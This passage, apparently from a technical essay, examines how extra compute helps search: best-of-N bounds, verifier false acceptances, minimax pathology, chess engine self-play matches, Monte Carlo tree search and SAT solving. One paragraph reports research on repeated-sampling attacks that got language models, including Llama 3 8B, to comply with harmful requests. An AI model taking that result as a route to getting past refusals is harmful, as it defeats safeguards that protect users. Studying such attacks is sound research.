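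The function m is the moment-generating function of the distribution. If m(t) is finite for some positive t, the expected value of the best of N candidates grows at most logarithmically with N. The proof does not assume independence, so the bound still holds when the candidates are generated in a more coordinated way, as long as each one comes from the same distribution.

Growth is even slower for a normal distribution. Measured in standard deviations above the mean, ln m(t) is t²/2, and the best choice of t gives a bound of √(2 ln N). The actual values are slightly lower, at about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000. Reaching 5 standard deviations, twice the gain from 100 draws, takes about two million draws.

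Heavy-tailed distributions are the exception. They produce extreme values so often that m(t) is infinite for every positive t, and the proof fails. If the chance that a candidate's quality exceeds x is 1/x² (for x above 1), the expected quality of the best of N candidates is about 1.8 × √N, so returns follow a power law. The expected best is about 18 from 100 candidates and 177 from 10,000. A system that proposes ideas whose values range over many orders of magnitude might get returns like these, provided that its judge can identify the rare excellent ones.

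The gain from generating more candidates also depends on the scale used to measure quality. Suppose the Elo ratings of a model's drafts of a chess program are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 100 points. The best of 100 drafts is about 250 points above average, and the best of 10,000 about 385. On Felten's exponentiated scale, the same drafts have a heavy-tailed distribution, so the logarithmic bound does not apply.

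### How a spread of difficulties produces a power law

On a single problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but across sets of problems, researchers often find that it falls only as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the hardest problems in the set.

After k attempts, a system has probably solved a problem if its p is well above 1/k, but not if it is well below. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k, and how fast it shrinks depends on how many very hard problems there are. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share eventually falls as k^(−b). They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power-law decline in the unsolved share implies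 a density of this form. If success rates are evenly distributed down to zero, b is 1 and doubling the attempts halves the unsolved share. With b = 0.3, halving it takes about ten times as many attempts.

The table compares three sets of problems on which a first attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average.

| Attempts | Every problem has p = 10% | p ranges evenly from 0 to 20% | Half have p = 20%, half have p = 0 |
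|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% unsolved | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 42% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.5% | 50% |

The average success rate on the first attempt is thus almost useless for predicting what more attempts will achieve. The distribution of success rates across problems is much more useful. When Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the success rates on individual problems in synthetic data, their estimate of the exponent had about a tenth of the relative error of an ordinary curve fit.

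They also used it to explain why one small model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception in tests of how often repeated attempts could get a language model to comply with harmful requests. Success against it rose faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

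So far the verifier has made no mistakes, or only few. Now suppose that one candidate in 100 is right and that the verifier judges 99% of candidates correctly, whether they are right or wrong. Out of 10,000 candidates it accepts 99 of the 100 right ones. It also accepts 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so exactly half the accepted answers are wrong. In general, the share of accepted answers that are right is

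ap / (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p))

where a is the verifier's accuracy, a formula that Krasniqi and colleagues call verification precision. The number of candidates doesn't appear in it. Drawing more raises the chance that the verifier accepts something but leaves the chance that an accepted answer is right at one half.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, derive a limit from this. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers are, no amount of resampling lets the weak model catch up. They found that this happens in practice on short programming tasks, where the verifier is a set of unit tests that check a program's output on a few inputs. Compared with stronger models, weaker models more often produced programs that passed these tests but failed a more thorough set.

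False rejections are much less serious than false acceptances. A verifier that rejects half the right answers doubles the number of attempts needed, which more computing power can supply. Stroebl and colleagues therefore treat proof checkers as a separate case, since a checker may fail to confirm a correct proof but never accepts a wrong one.

False acceptances do the most harm on hard problems. If only 1% of attempts are correct, a verifier can pass only about one wrong answer in 1,900 if 95% of accepted answers are to be right. When problems vary in difficulty, this gets worse as sampling continues, because the easy problems tend to get accepted answers first and the hard ones remain. If success rates are spread evenly down to zero, the problems that still have no accepted answer after k attempts have an average success rate of about 1/k. With a verifier that passes 1% of wrong answers,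 the next accepted answer is about as likely to be wrong as right after 100 attempts, and more likely to be wrong after that.

If wrong answers do damage, more sampling can have negative returns even when computing is free. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, and the verifier passes a fraction f of wrong answers, the system in this example should stop after about 1/(cf) attempts. That is 100 attempts for f = 1% and c = 1, but only 5 for f = 5% and c = 4. Stroebl and colleagues found optimal numbers in the same range on their programming tasks, often below ten, and sometimes zero for weak models when wrong answers did a lot of harm.

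Spending compute on the verifier instead can help a great deal. In the example with 99% accuracy, adding a second check whose errors are independent of the first raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 50% to 99%. Running the same unit tests twice doesn't help, because an incorrect program that passes them once will pass them again.

### Choosing by a noisy score

A judge that ranks candidates, as in best-of-N, tends to choose one it has overrated, because each score is the candidate's true quality plus some error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the winner's expected gain in quality over an average candidate is the gain a perfect judge would achieve multiplied by the correlation between score and quality.

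If the judge's errors are as large as the real differences between candidates, its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. The winner of 100 draws then scores about 3.5 standard deviations of true quality above average, but its true quality is only 1.8 above. Further draws still help, but this judge needs about 3,000 to match what a perfect judge gets from 100.

Rare large errors are more dangerous than frequent small ones. For example, a judge might rank candidates perfectly except for one in 1,000, which is only of average quality but mistakenly gets an enormous score. The table shows the expected true quality of the candidate this judge chooses, in standard deviations above the mean.

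| Candidates | Perfect judge | Judge with normal errors | Judge that one in 1,000 fools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With ten candidates, the third judge is nearly perfect and clearly better than the second. With 10,000, it is almost certain to score some candidate far too high, and the system does no better than picking at random. The same happens with any independent error that has a heavy tail when quality does not, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme quality. A small trial of best-of-N can't reveal this failure, because the errors that cause it rarely appear among so few candidates.

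### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

A game program that uses minimax search, the procedure in Shannon's example, also chooses by a noisy score, because it works back from estimates at the bottom of the tree. In 1980 Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently analysed how minimax affects the errors in those estimates, and both concluded that searching deeper could make decisions worse.

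Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, reprints the argument. Every position is either won or lost for the side to move, with b moves in each, and the heuristic misjudges a small fraction p of positions at random. With b = 2, the proportions stay the same at every level if 38.2% of positions are lost. We can then follow the errors up by one ply:

- In a lost position (38.2%), both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. Misjudging either of them makes the position look won, so the error rate is about 2p.
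- In a position with exactly one winning move (47.2%), misjudging that move makes the position look lost. The error rate is about p.
- In a position with two winning moves (14.6%), the program would have to misjudge both, which almost never happens.

The average is 0.382 × 2p + 0.472 × p, or 1.24p, so each ply of search multiplies the error rate by 1.24. The factor grows with the number of moves and reaches 2.82 when b = 40. With 40 moves, a 1% error rate grows to about 8% after two plies.

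Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that for an infinite class of game trees with independent errors, the chance of choosing the correct move approaches that of a random choice as the search gets deeper, provided the search doesn't reach the end of the game. Deeper search makes it more likely that all the moves receive the same value, in which case the program has to pick at random.

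This result was odd because chess and checkers programs were getting stronger with depth. It also did not depend on an artificial model of error. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the same effect in a simple game that Judea Pearl had invented for other purposes. Two players take turns dividing a board of random 1s and 0s, one vertically and the other horizontally, and keeping one part, until a single square remains and decides the winner. The natural heuristic, counting the favourable squares, becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game, but deeper search still made play worse in the longer games.

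Nau then changed only how the board is filled. In the new version, each possible move has a random value of +1 or −1, and the winner depends on the sign of the total along the path played. Positions that are one move apart share most of their total, so they tend to be about equally strong. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, simulated 3,200 games of each kind for a range of sizes. With five options a move and seven moves left, the program chose correctly this often:

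| Search depth | Pearl's game | Version with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

At depth 6 the search is close enough to the end for the heuristic to make no mistakes.

Similarity between neighbouring positions is probably the most widely accepted explanation of why deeper search reduces errors in real games. Chess is like Nau's second game in this respect, since a player who is a rook ahead is still a rook ahead after most moves. Beal added this similarity to the original model by letting a fraction of positions come in families that are all won or all lost. This makes positions with only one winning move rarer, and in those positions a single mistake hides the win. With 16 moves per position, deeper search reduces errors once the fraction is above about 0.3. Beal measured a fraction of 0.7 to 0.8 in the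 chess endgame of king and pawn against king, where every outcome is known. With a fraction of 0.75 and eight moves per position, Beal's formula predicts that each extra ply of search roughly halves the error rate.

Other explanations don't rely on similarity. Nau reports that Pearl showed that in one class of games, the heuristic's error has to fall by more than half with every ply to avoid the problem, but that the problem disappears if games can end suddenly at any depth. A deeper search finds more of these endings, whose results are exact.

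In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek (2008) attributes the fault to using only two values, win and loss. If positions have a numerical value and each move changes it by a limited amount, positions near the start of a balanced search are close to the line between winning and losing. Many positions deeper in the search are far from that line, so the same amount of noise rarely pushes them across it. Luštrek showed that this alone is enough to make deeper search help. The problem returns if the heuristic has too few distinct values, and it is more likely when there are many moves to choose from. Each of these mechanisms works in its own model, but real games have all of them to some degree, so it is hard to say how much each contributes in chess.

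Nau also tried replacing minimax with a rule that treats the estimates as probabilities of winning and combines them by multiplication. In Pearl's game this rule removed the problem and produced noticeably more correct decisions, but it won only slightly more games than minimax in a tournament between the two.

Looking ahead can also be harmful in real games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found such situations in two chess endgames, in a modified version of the board game kalah and in the 8-puzzle, a small sliding-tile puzzle. Luštrek reports that the effect is common but weak when programs find routes across the maps of commercial computer games. It has other causes there. One is that a program that looks d steps ahead searches again only after taking d steps, so a program that searches less deeply has more chances to correct its mistakes.

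Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau argue in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* that every game either player could win should have some regions where searching deeper leads to worse decisions, even if deeper search helps overall. They modified minimax to recognise these regions and stop searching early there.

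## Experiments with chess and other board games

Deeper search wins far more chess games than it loses, even if it leads to worse moves in some positions. Programmers measure how much it helps by having a program play a copy of itself that searches less deeply or has less time. Both copies use the same heuristic, so only the amount of search can explain the result.

### Matches between copies of one program

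Ken Thompson published the first experiment of this kind in 1982, using his machine Belle, then the world computer chess champion. Each copy of Belle played 20 games against a copy that searched one ply deeper, at depths from three to eight plies. Each extra ply added about 246 Elo points on average, and the gain showed no sign of declining. At an effective branching factor of 6, a ply takes about 2.6 doublings of compute, so the gain was about 95 points per doubling.

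Others repeated the experiment over the next fifteen years. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected their results:

| Program | Year | Total games | Games per match | Average gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 100 | 20 | 246 per ply |
| Belle | 1983 | 300 | 20 | 217 per ply |
| TechMate | 1988 | 6,882 | 32 or more | 156 per doubling of time |
| Hitech and Lotech | 1990 | 1,056 | 16 | 195 and 232 per ply |
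| Zugzwang | 1994 | 450 | 50 | 109 per doubling of speed |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 120 | 20 | 228 per ply |
| The Turk | 1997 | 480 | 80 | about 200 per ply |

Heinz showed that these matches were too short to tell whether the returns were as steady as they look. For example, Belle at five plies beat Belle at four by 14.5 points to 5.5, a difference of 168 Elo points. Heinz's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 430 Elo points for that difference. The gain per ply could have halved during the experiment without anyone noticing. Heinz estimated that a match needs at least 1,000 games to detect diminishing returns.

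Heinz then ran matches of that size with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. In a preliminary match of 2,500 games between identical copies, White scored 51.4%, so the openings were fair. The main experiment took 14,650 games.

| Depths | Games | Deeper copy wins | Draws | Deeper copy loses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
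| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

Heinz concluded with 95% confidence that an extra ply is worth less at greater depths, though the data did not show exactly how fast its value falls. Haworth (2003) recalculated the confidence levels and found them higher than Heinz had thought.

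The deeper copy loses about 11% of games throughout the table, but further down, more of its wins turn into draws. These draws explain only part of the decline in its rating gain, which falls by nearly half. Ignoring draws, the deeper copy wins 4.2 games for each loss at the top of the table and 3.0 at the bottom, a fall of about a quarter on a logarithmic scale like Elo's.

The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Depth* records the objection that a fair test would compare the gain from searching 6 plies instead of 5 with the gain from searching 12 instead of 10, since the proportional increase in depth is the same. Heinz's gains for the last two plies add up to about 185 points, more than the 159 for 6 plies against 5, so by that standard Fritz's returns had not diminished. But if every ply multiplies the computation by a similar factor, going from 10 plies to 12 multiplies it by that factor twice.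 Heinz's comparison therefore seems the right one for measuring returns to compute.

Gains per ply are also hard to compare across programs, because the compute needed to search one ply deeper varies. According to the same page, Ed Schröder, who tested the program ProDeo against itself, put its branching factor at about 2, so each extra ply takes only about one doubling of compute.

### Why checkers and Othello flattened first

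Before Heinz's experiment, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) had reported in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that in Othello and checkers, each additional ply improved play less than the one before. In chess, a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent kept scoring roughly 80% of the points as search depth increased. They argued that chess has diminishing returns too, but that programs searching up to nine plies made so many errors that match results did not show it.

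A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that each extra ply removes two thirds of a program's serious errors, that whoever makes the last serious error loses, and that a game without any is a draw. If errors occur independently, the matches come out like this:

| Serious errors per game by the shallower copy | Draws | Score of the deeper copy | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | practically none | 75% | 191 |
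| 3 | 2% | 75% | 187 |
| 1 | 26% | 68% | 134 |
| 0.33 | 64% | 59% | 63 |
| 0.11 | 86% | 53% | 24 |

The deeper copy improves by the same proportion in every row. Each ply adds nearly the same number of Elo points while errors are common, but the gain drops sharply once they are rare. Chess programs of the 1980s probably belonged near the top of the table. The model doesn't fit Heinz's results completely, since it predicts that the deeper copy's losses fall along with its wins.

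Checkers programs reach diminishing returns sooner than chess programs because checkers offers fewer chances to make a losing mistake. Fierz (2003), in a forum thread titled *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, explained why. Players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly. By 1994 the developers of the checkers program Chinook had computed perfect play for all endings with up to eight pieces. A program's search can reach these endings almost from the start of the game, which leaves perhaps 10 to 20 moves on which it can still make a losing mistake, compared with about 100 in chess. Searching ten plies deeper might therefore halve the number of risky moves in checkers but only reduce it from 100 to 90 in chess.

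Fierz also calculated that Chinook's 40-game matches were too short to give statistically significant results, then repeated the experiment in much longer matches with another checkers program and got the same result. Fierz added that if a shortage of risky moves caused the diminishing returns, chess would not show them. But experiments with Fritz had already shown diminishing returns in chess, so that shortage can't be the only cause.

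Diminishing returns don't imply that a program is close to perfect. In 1992 Chinook lost a match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, by two wins to four. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (1993), Chinook's developers Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues concluded that brute force alone would not be enough to beat human champions at games as complex as checkers.

The gain from extra search also depends on the quality of the heuristic. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) starts from the premise that perfect knowledge makes search unnecessary and exhaustive search makes knowledge unnecessary. In a newsgroup discussion started by Jouni Uski, Junghanns summarized the group's finding that the worse a program's knowledge is, the more it gains from search and the later its returns diminish. Lotech, a version of Hitech with much of its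 chess knowledge removed, did gain more per ply than Hitech, but Junghanns declined to draw conclusions from 16-game matches.

Guid and Bratko later tested three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that diminishing returns depend on the quality of the evaluation function and the value of the position. Stockfish is another example of knowledge replacing computation. According to *Useful data*, tables of perfect endgame play added about 15 Elo points to versions 6 to 11, but only 3 to version 15, which used a neural network as its heuristic.

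Another way to look for diminishing returns is to count how often an extra ply changes the chosen move. Heinz describes a test in which the program Crafty searched 347 positions to 14 plies. From 9 plies onwards, each extra ply changed its choice in about 15% to 17% of positions, with hardly any decline. Heinz's own program, DarkThought, still changed its choice in about 15% of positions at 16 plies. Fritz's gains were falling over part of the same range, which may mean that the later changes were more often between moves of nearly equal value, though the tests used different programs.

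### Newer engines

Later tests covered a far wider range of compute. In one series, the engine Houdini 3 played against itself with twice as many nodes per move:

| Nodes per move | Elo gain from the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

In a similar test, Stockfish 8 gained about 300 rating points per doubling of its search budget when the budget was tiny, about 70 in the range where engines usually play, and about 30 after some ten doublings. The gain per doubling fell below 70 points at around 1 million nodes per move, compared with around 4 million for Houdini, so returns depend on the engine as well as the game. The last doubling, from 45 to 90 seconds, added 14 points, but that match had 100 games, too few to distinguish 14 points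 from 30 or from zero.

*Doubling of time control*, a forum thread whose contributors include duncan and Laskos, shows the same pattern for the engine Komodo. Eight doublings of the time control, starting from ten seconds a side, added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points. One contributor fitted a curve that levels off about 860 points above the starting strength and predicts only 33, 20, 11 and 7 points for the next four doublings. Laskos took this to mean that a doubling would add nothing at a rating of 3700 to 3800, where every game between two copies of the engine would be a draw.

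By November 2020 Stockfish 12 had reached a rating of about 3700 and had lost only 13 of 1,390 blitz games. Laskos then withdrew the general claim, because such figures depend on the openings, the opponents and the way the rating formula treats draws. With unbalanced openings, strong engines still beat each other. Laskos also thought that a perfect player could have a lower rating than some imperfect ones. Against a weak opponent, a program that only avoids losing may draw a game that another program would win by setting traps.

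*Useful data* can be used to estimate how much of the flattening comes from draws. Its tests matched Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17, first with equal time and then with up to eight times as long for Stockfish 14. The developers play each opening twice with colours reversed. Besides ordinary Elo, they report a measure that ignores tied pairs of games and compares how many pairs each engine won. The table shows how much Stockfish 14 gained on each measure when given eight times as long.

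| Time for Stockfish 14 | Openings | Gain in Elo | Gain when tied pairs are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 80 seconds | Favouring one side | 183 | 202 |
| 10 to 80 seconds | Ordinary | 123 | 193 |
| 60 to 480 seconds | Favouring one side | 118 | 171 |
| 60 to 480 seconds | Ordinary | 64 | 157 |

With ordinary openings, the Elo gain fell by nearly half between the shorter and the longer games, but the gain on the measure that ignores ties fell by only about a fifth. Returns do seem to diminish, but much less than one would think from the Elo gains alone.

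Draws also make different versions of an engine look more alike. On the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 18 leads Stockfish 11 by 395 points in the shortest games, 244 in longer ones and 225 in the longest. But Stockfish 14 needs a larger multiple of Stockfish 17's thinking time to match it in longer games than in shorter ones, so the shrinking lead doesn't mean that better algorithms matter less when there is more time.

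### Monte Carlo tree search

The engines described above start with a set search depth, then extend some lines and cut others short. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which followed AlphaGo and learned entirely by playing against itself, uses Monte Carlo tree search instead. This method builds the tree one position at a time and mostly explores the moves that look best so far.

One neural network does the work of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. Its policy assigns each legal move a probability P of being the right one. One round of the search is called a simulation:

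1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the average value the program has found after that move, n is how often it has tried the move, N is how often it has visited the position, and c is a constant.
2. When it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it.
3. It includes the new value in the average Q of every move on the path, counted from the point of view of the player who made the move.

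When the budget runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times and c is 1.5. It has tried one move 80 times, with P = 0.6 and an average value of 0.55. Its score is 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 81, or 0.66. The program has tried a second, less likely move only four times, with P = 0.05 and an average value of 0.50. That move's score is 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.05 × 10 / 5, or 0.65, so the program tries the first move again. If the first move's average value then falls to 0.53, its score falls to 0.64 and the second move gets the next simulation.

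The policy thus narrows the tree without permanently ruling out any move. Because Q is an average, one badly wrong estimate has less influence than in minimax, where it alone can decide the result.

AlphaZero trains its neural network to imitate its search, which chooses better moves than the network would alone. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

### Training compute against search compute

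A developer can therefore make a program stronger either by training the network for longer or by running more simulations per move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size, and an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

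Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played one another in matches of 1,024 games, with a search of 64 nodes per move. On every board, strength stayed near the level of random play at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and levelled off at perfect play.

Each step up in board size multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by about seven. That is still exponential growth, but it is far slower than the growth in the number of possible board arrangements. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be black, white or empty, which multiplies the number of arrangements by 3^17, or about 129 million. The network evidently learned patterns that hold across huge numbers of positions.

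Jones then took snapshots of networks trained on the 9 × 9 board and varied the search during play from 1 node to 512. More search made them stronger, along the same kind of S-shaped curve. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed only about one fifteenth of the search to play equally well, down to a minimum of one node. The networks had all trained with the same size of search, so the differences along each curve come entirely from the search during play, as *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) points out. A curve fitted in that paper to part of Jones's data accurately predicted the rest.

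The exchange rate surprised Jones, who had expected compute to help much more during play than in training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all positions.

The rate also suggests how to divide compute between training and search. Near any point on Jones's line, cutting training compute by 1% requires about 1.18% more search to keep the same strength. Total compute is therefore lowest when training uses about 1.18 times as much as all the searching the system will ever do. The more games a system will play, the more it should be trained and the less it should search per game.

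Jones noticed that a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. The same is true of a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time, whatever distribution the numbers come from. Jones suggested that playing Hex might amount to picking the best from a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to compute, but treated the match as a possible coincidence. The match is only approximate, because the toy game implies a gain of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute and Jones measured about 500.

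*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes results by Neumann and Gros for Connect Four and Pentago that are similar to those for Hex.

### Chess without search

If training can replace search, a network with enough training should play well without searching. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), from Google DeepMind, tested this in chess with networks that don't build a search tree. The table gives their ratings in a tournament that included other engines. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

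| Network playing without tree search | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, value | 1992 |
| DeepMind transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 |
| DeepMind transformer, 136 million parameters | 2259 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy | 2292 |
| DeepMind transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value | 2418 |

The largest DeepMind network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in blitz games against people on the website Lichess. This rating is on a different scale from the tournament ratings.

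*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's newer BT4 network also plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone. In the paper's own test against a person, BT4 played only five games and won them all, against a player rated just over 2100.

Training these networks still required search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the DeepMind work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network, and the Leela networks learned from games played with search. The developers ran the search during training, and the network can reuse the results in every later game. This agrees with Jones's finding that training and search can replace each other.

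Networks can also recognise features of a position that a search has trouble finding. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* gives an example of a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can never break through. The network found the only move that draws and evaluated the position correctly. A search that relies on counting material may examine many lines in which the stronger side keeps its advantage, yet never establish that the advantage is useless.

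Still, the best programs use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 list of engine ratings in which Stockfish is rated 3652 and Leela, with search, 3444.

### More search for one small network

In *Efficient Thinking*, Alsakka (2026) measured how much search improves the play of an unchanging network. The network has 3.45 million parameters, about one-eightieth as many as DeepMind's largest, and was trained on positions that Stockfish had evaluated. Alsakka rated it from its games against Stockfish at several fixed levels.

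| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2448 | |
| 800 | 2734 | 286 |
| 1,600 | 2780 | 46 |
| 3,200 | 2839 | 59 |
| 6,400 | 2903 | 64 |
| 12,800 | 2967 | 64 |

Alsakka estimates the later gains at about 55 points per doubling and finds no sign of a limit. But the ratings have errors of 76 to 115 points, larger than the gain from any single step after the first. If those errors are independent, the last four doublings together added 233 points, give or take about 140, or an average of 24 to 93 points per doubling. The data clearly show that search kept helping, but not whether its returns were rising or falling.

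The gain from the first 800 simulations is even less certain. Against an earlier set of opponents, the same network scored about 2150 without search and 2800 with 800 simulations, a difference of about 650 points instead of 286. Going from one evaluation to 800 takes 9.6 doublings, so the gain was between 30 and 68 points per doubling, a range that includes the later rate of 55.

The kind of search also mattered. With alpha-beta search, searching one ply ahead made the network slightly weaker, because the program would capture a piece without accounting for the recapture. Deeper alpha-beta search helped, but the rating levelled off at around 2550. Alsakka attributes this to alpha-beta search amplifying the network's errors, which Monte Carlo tree search averages out.

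By comparison, training on eight times as much data added about 90 points, and doubling the number of parameters made no measurable difference. Search looks like the best use of compute here, although it needs more of it on every move, unlike training, which is done once.

In Alsakka's tests, the network with 3,200 simulations was 260 points stronger than the same network with 800 when the two played each other, but their ratings against Stockfish differed by only 105 points. This matters for all the experiments in this section, because matches between copies of one program may greatly overstate how much search helps against other opponents.

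In the other result, a new search procedure seemed to match ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with about a fifth of the computing time. In a direct match of thousands of games, it was about 200 points weaker than the ordinary method with the same number of simulations, and no better with the same computing time. The original ratings had been too imprecise to show the difference, the same fault Heinz found in the early chess experiments.

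### What board games leave out

Board games suit search well because the program has the exact rules and can work out which position any move leads to, as reliably 20 plies deep as at one ply. A plan for the real world depends on predictions, and their errors compound. If each of 50 steps is 99% reliable, all of them go as expected only about 60% of the time. More computing power would let a system examine more plans, but it wouldn't by itself make the predictions more accurate.

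Simulating a board game is also very fast. Jones could play about 1,000 test games per second on one graphics processor. But when testing an idea means growing cells or building a prototype, the experiment may limit progress no matter how much compute is available.

The rules of a game also determine the winner without error, which gives self-play something to learn from. Alsakka argues that search and self-training can only bring out what a system already contains, unless something outside it (such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a real experiment) supplies new information. This fits AlphaZero, which surpassed human players using only the rules, but Alsakka's own experiments are weak evidence for the claim. Self-play with the small network stalled below the level the network had reached by learning from Stockfish, which Alsakka attributes to having only two computers.

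The diminishing returns in chess do not carry over directly to other kinds of reasoning. Much of the decline in returns comes from draws, and a scientific problem has no opponent who can hold a draw. A chess game also combines many small advantages into one result, so a slight improvement in the average move can raise the score a great deal. Slightly better thinking may not help as much on a task that depends on one difficult insight.

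The games show that the value of extra search depends on the system doing the searching. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known language model that had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. By contrast, a specialised network with 270 million parameters plays at grandmaster level without searching.

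## Experiments with planners and constraint solvers

Possibilities also multiply with problem size in tasks that have no opponent, such as scheduling a factory or checking a circuit design. Much of the evidence on how much extra compute helps with these tasks comes from Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula consists of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions on them, called clauses. Each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The solver must find values that satisfy every clause or prove that none exist. With n variables there are 2^n combinations, and SAT is NP-hard. Engineers and mathematicians translate many other problems into SAT, so a better solver helps with all of them.

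### Learning from dead ends

In the early 1990s the dominant complete method was DPLL, named after the initials of its four inventors. It guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the last one must be true, and that may settle other clauses. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it goes back to its most recent guess and tries the opposite value.

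Suppose a solver guesses that x is true, then guesses values for 50 unrelated variables, then guesses that a is true. One clause requires b to be true whenever a is. Another requires c to be true whenever x and b both are, and a third forbids b and c from both being true. So x and a can't both be true, and the solver changes a to false. But if it later changes one of the 50 unrelated guesses, it may try a again and run into the same contradiction. In the worst case, it does this for all 2^50 combinations of the unrelated variables.

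Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which became the dominant method in the late 1990s, traces a contradiction to its causes. Here the solver finds that x and b can't both be true and adds this to the formula as a new clause. It then jumps back to its guess about x and derives that b is false, and so is a. The new clause holds everywhere in the search, so a single dead end can rule out an enormous number of combinations.

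Donald Knuth wrote a DPLL solver and a CDCL solver in a uniform style, which makes them easy to compare. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran both on 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each, on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. The CDCL solver solved 31 problems on the old computer and 98 on the new one, while the DPLL solver went from 6 to 4. Simplifying each formula with another program first also helped, raising the DPLL solver's total on the new computer from 4 to 45.

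### Why formulas with millions of variables can be easy

The number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a formula is. Green, Le Goues and Brown note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) that solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables, and that formulas from real applications tend to be much easier than average. By contrast, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues chose 100 test problems for *Learning How to Cube* (2026) from formulas with at most 600 variables, and the established solver Glucose failed to solve 34 of them within 24 hours each.

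Some of those small formulas were random. In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three variables picked at random, and a coin toss decides whether each has to be true or false. Any given combination of values satisfies a clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has on average

2^n × (7/8)^m

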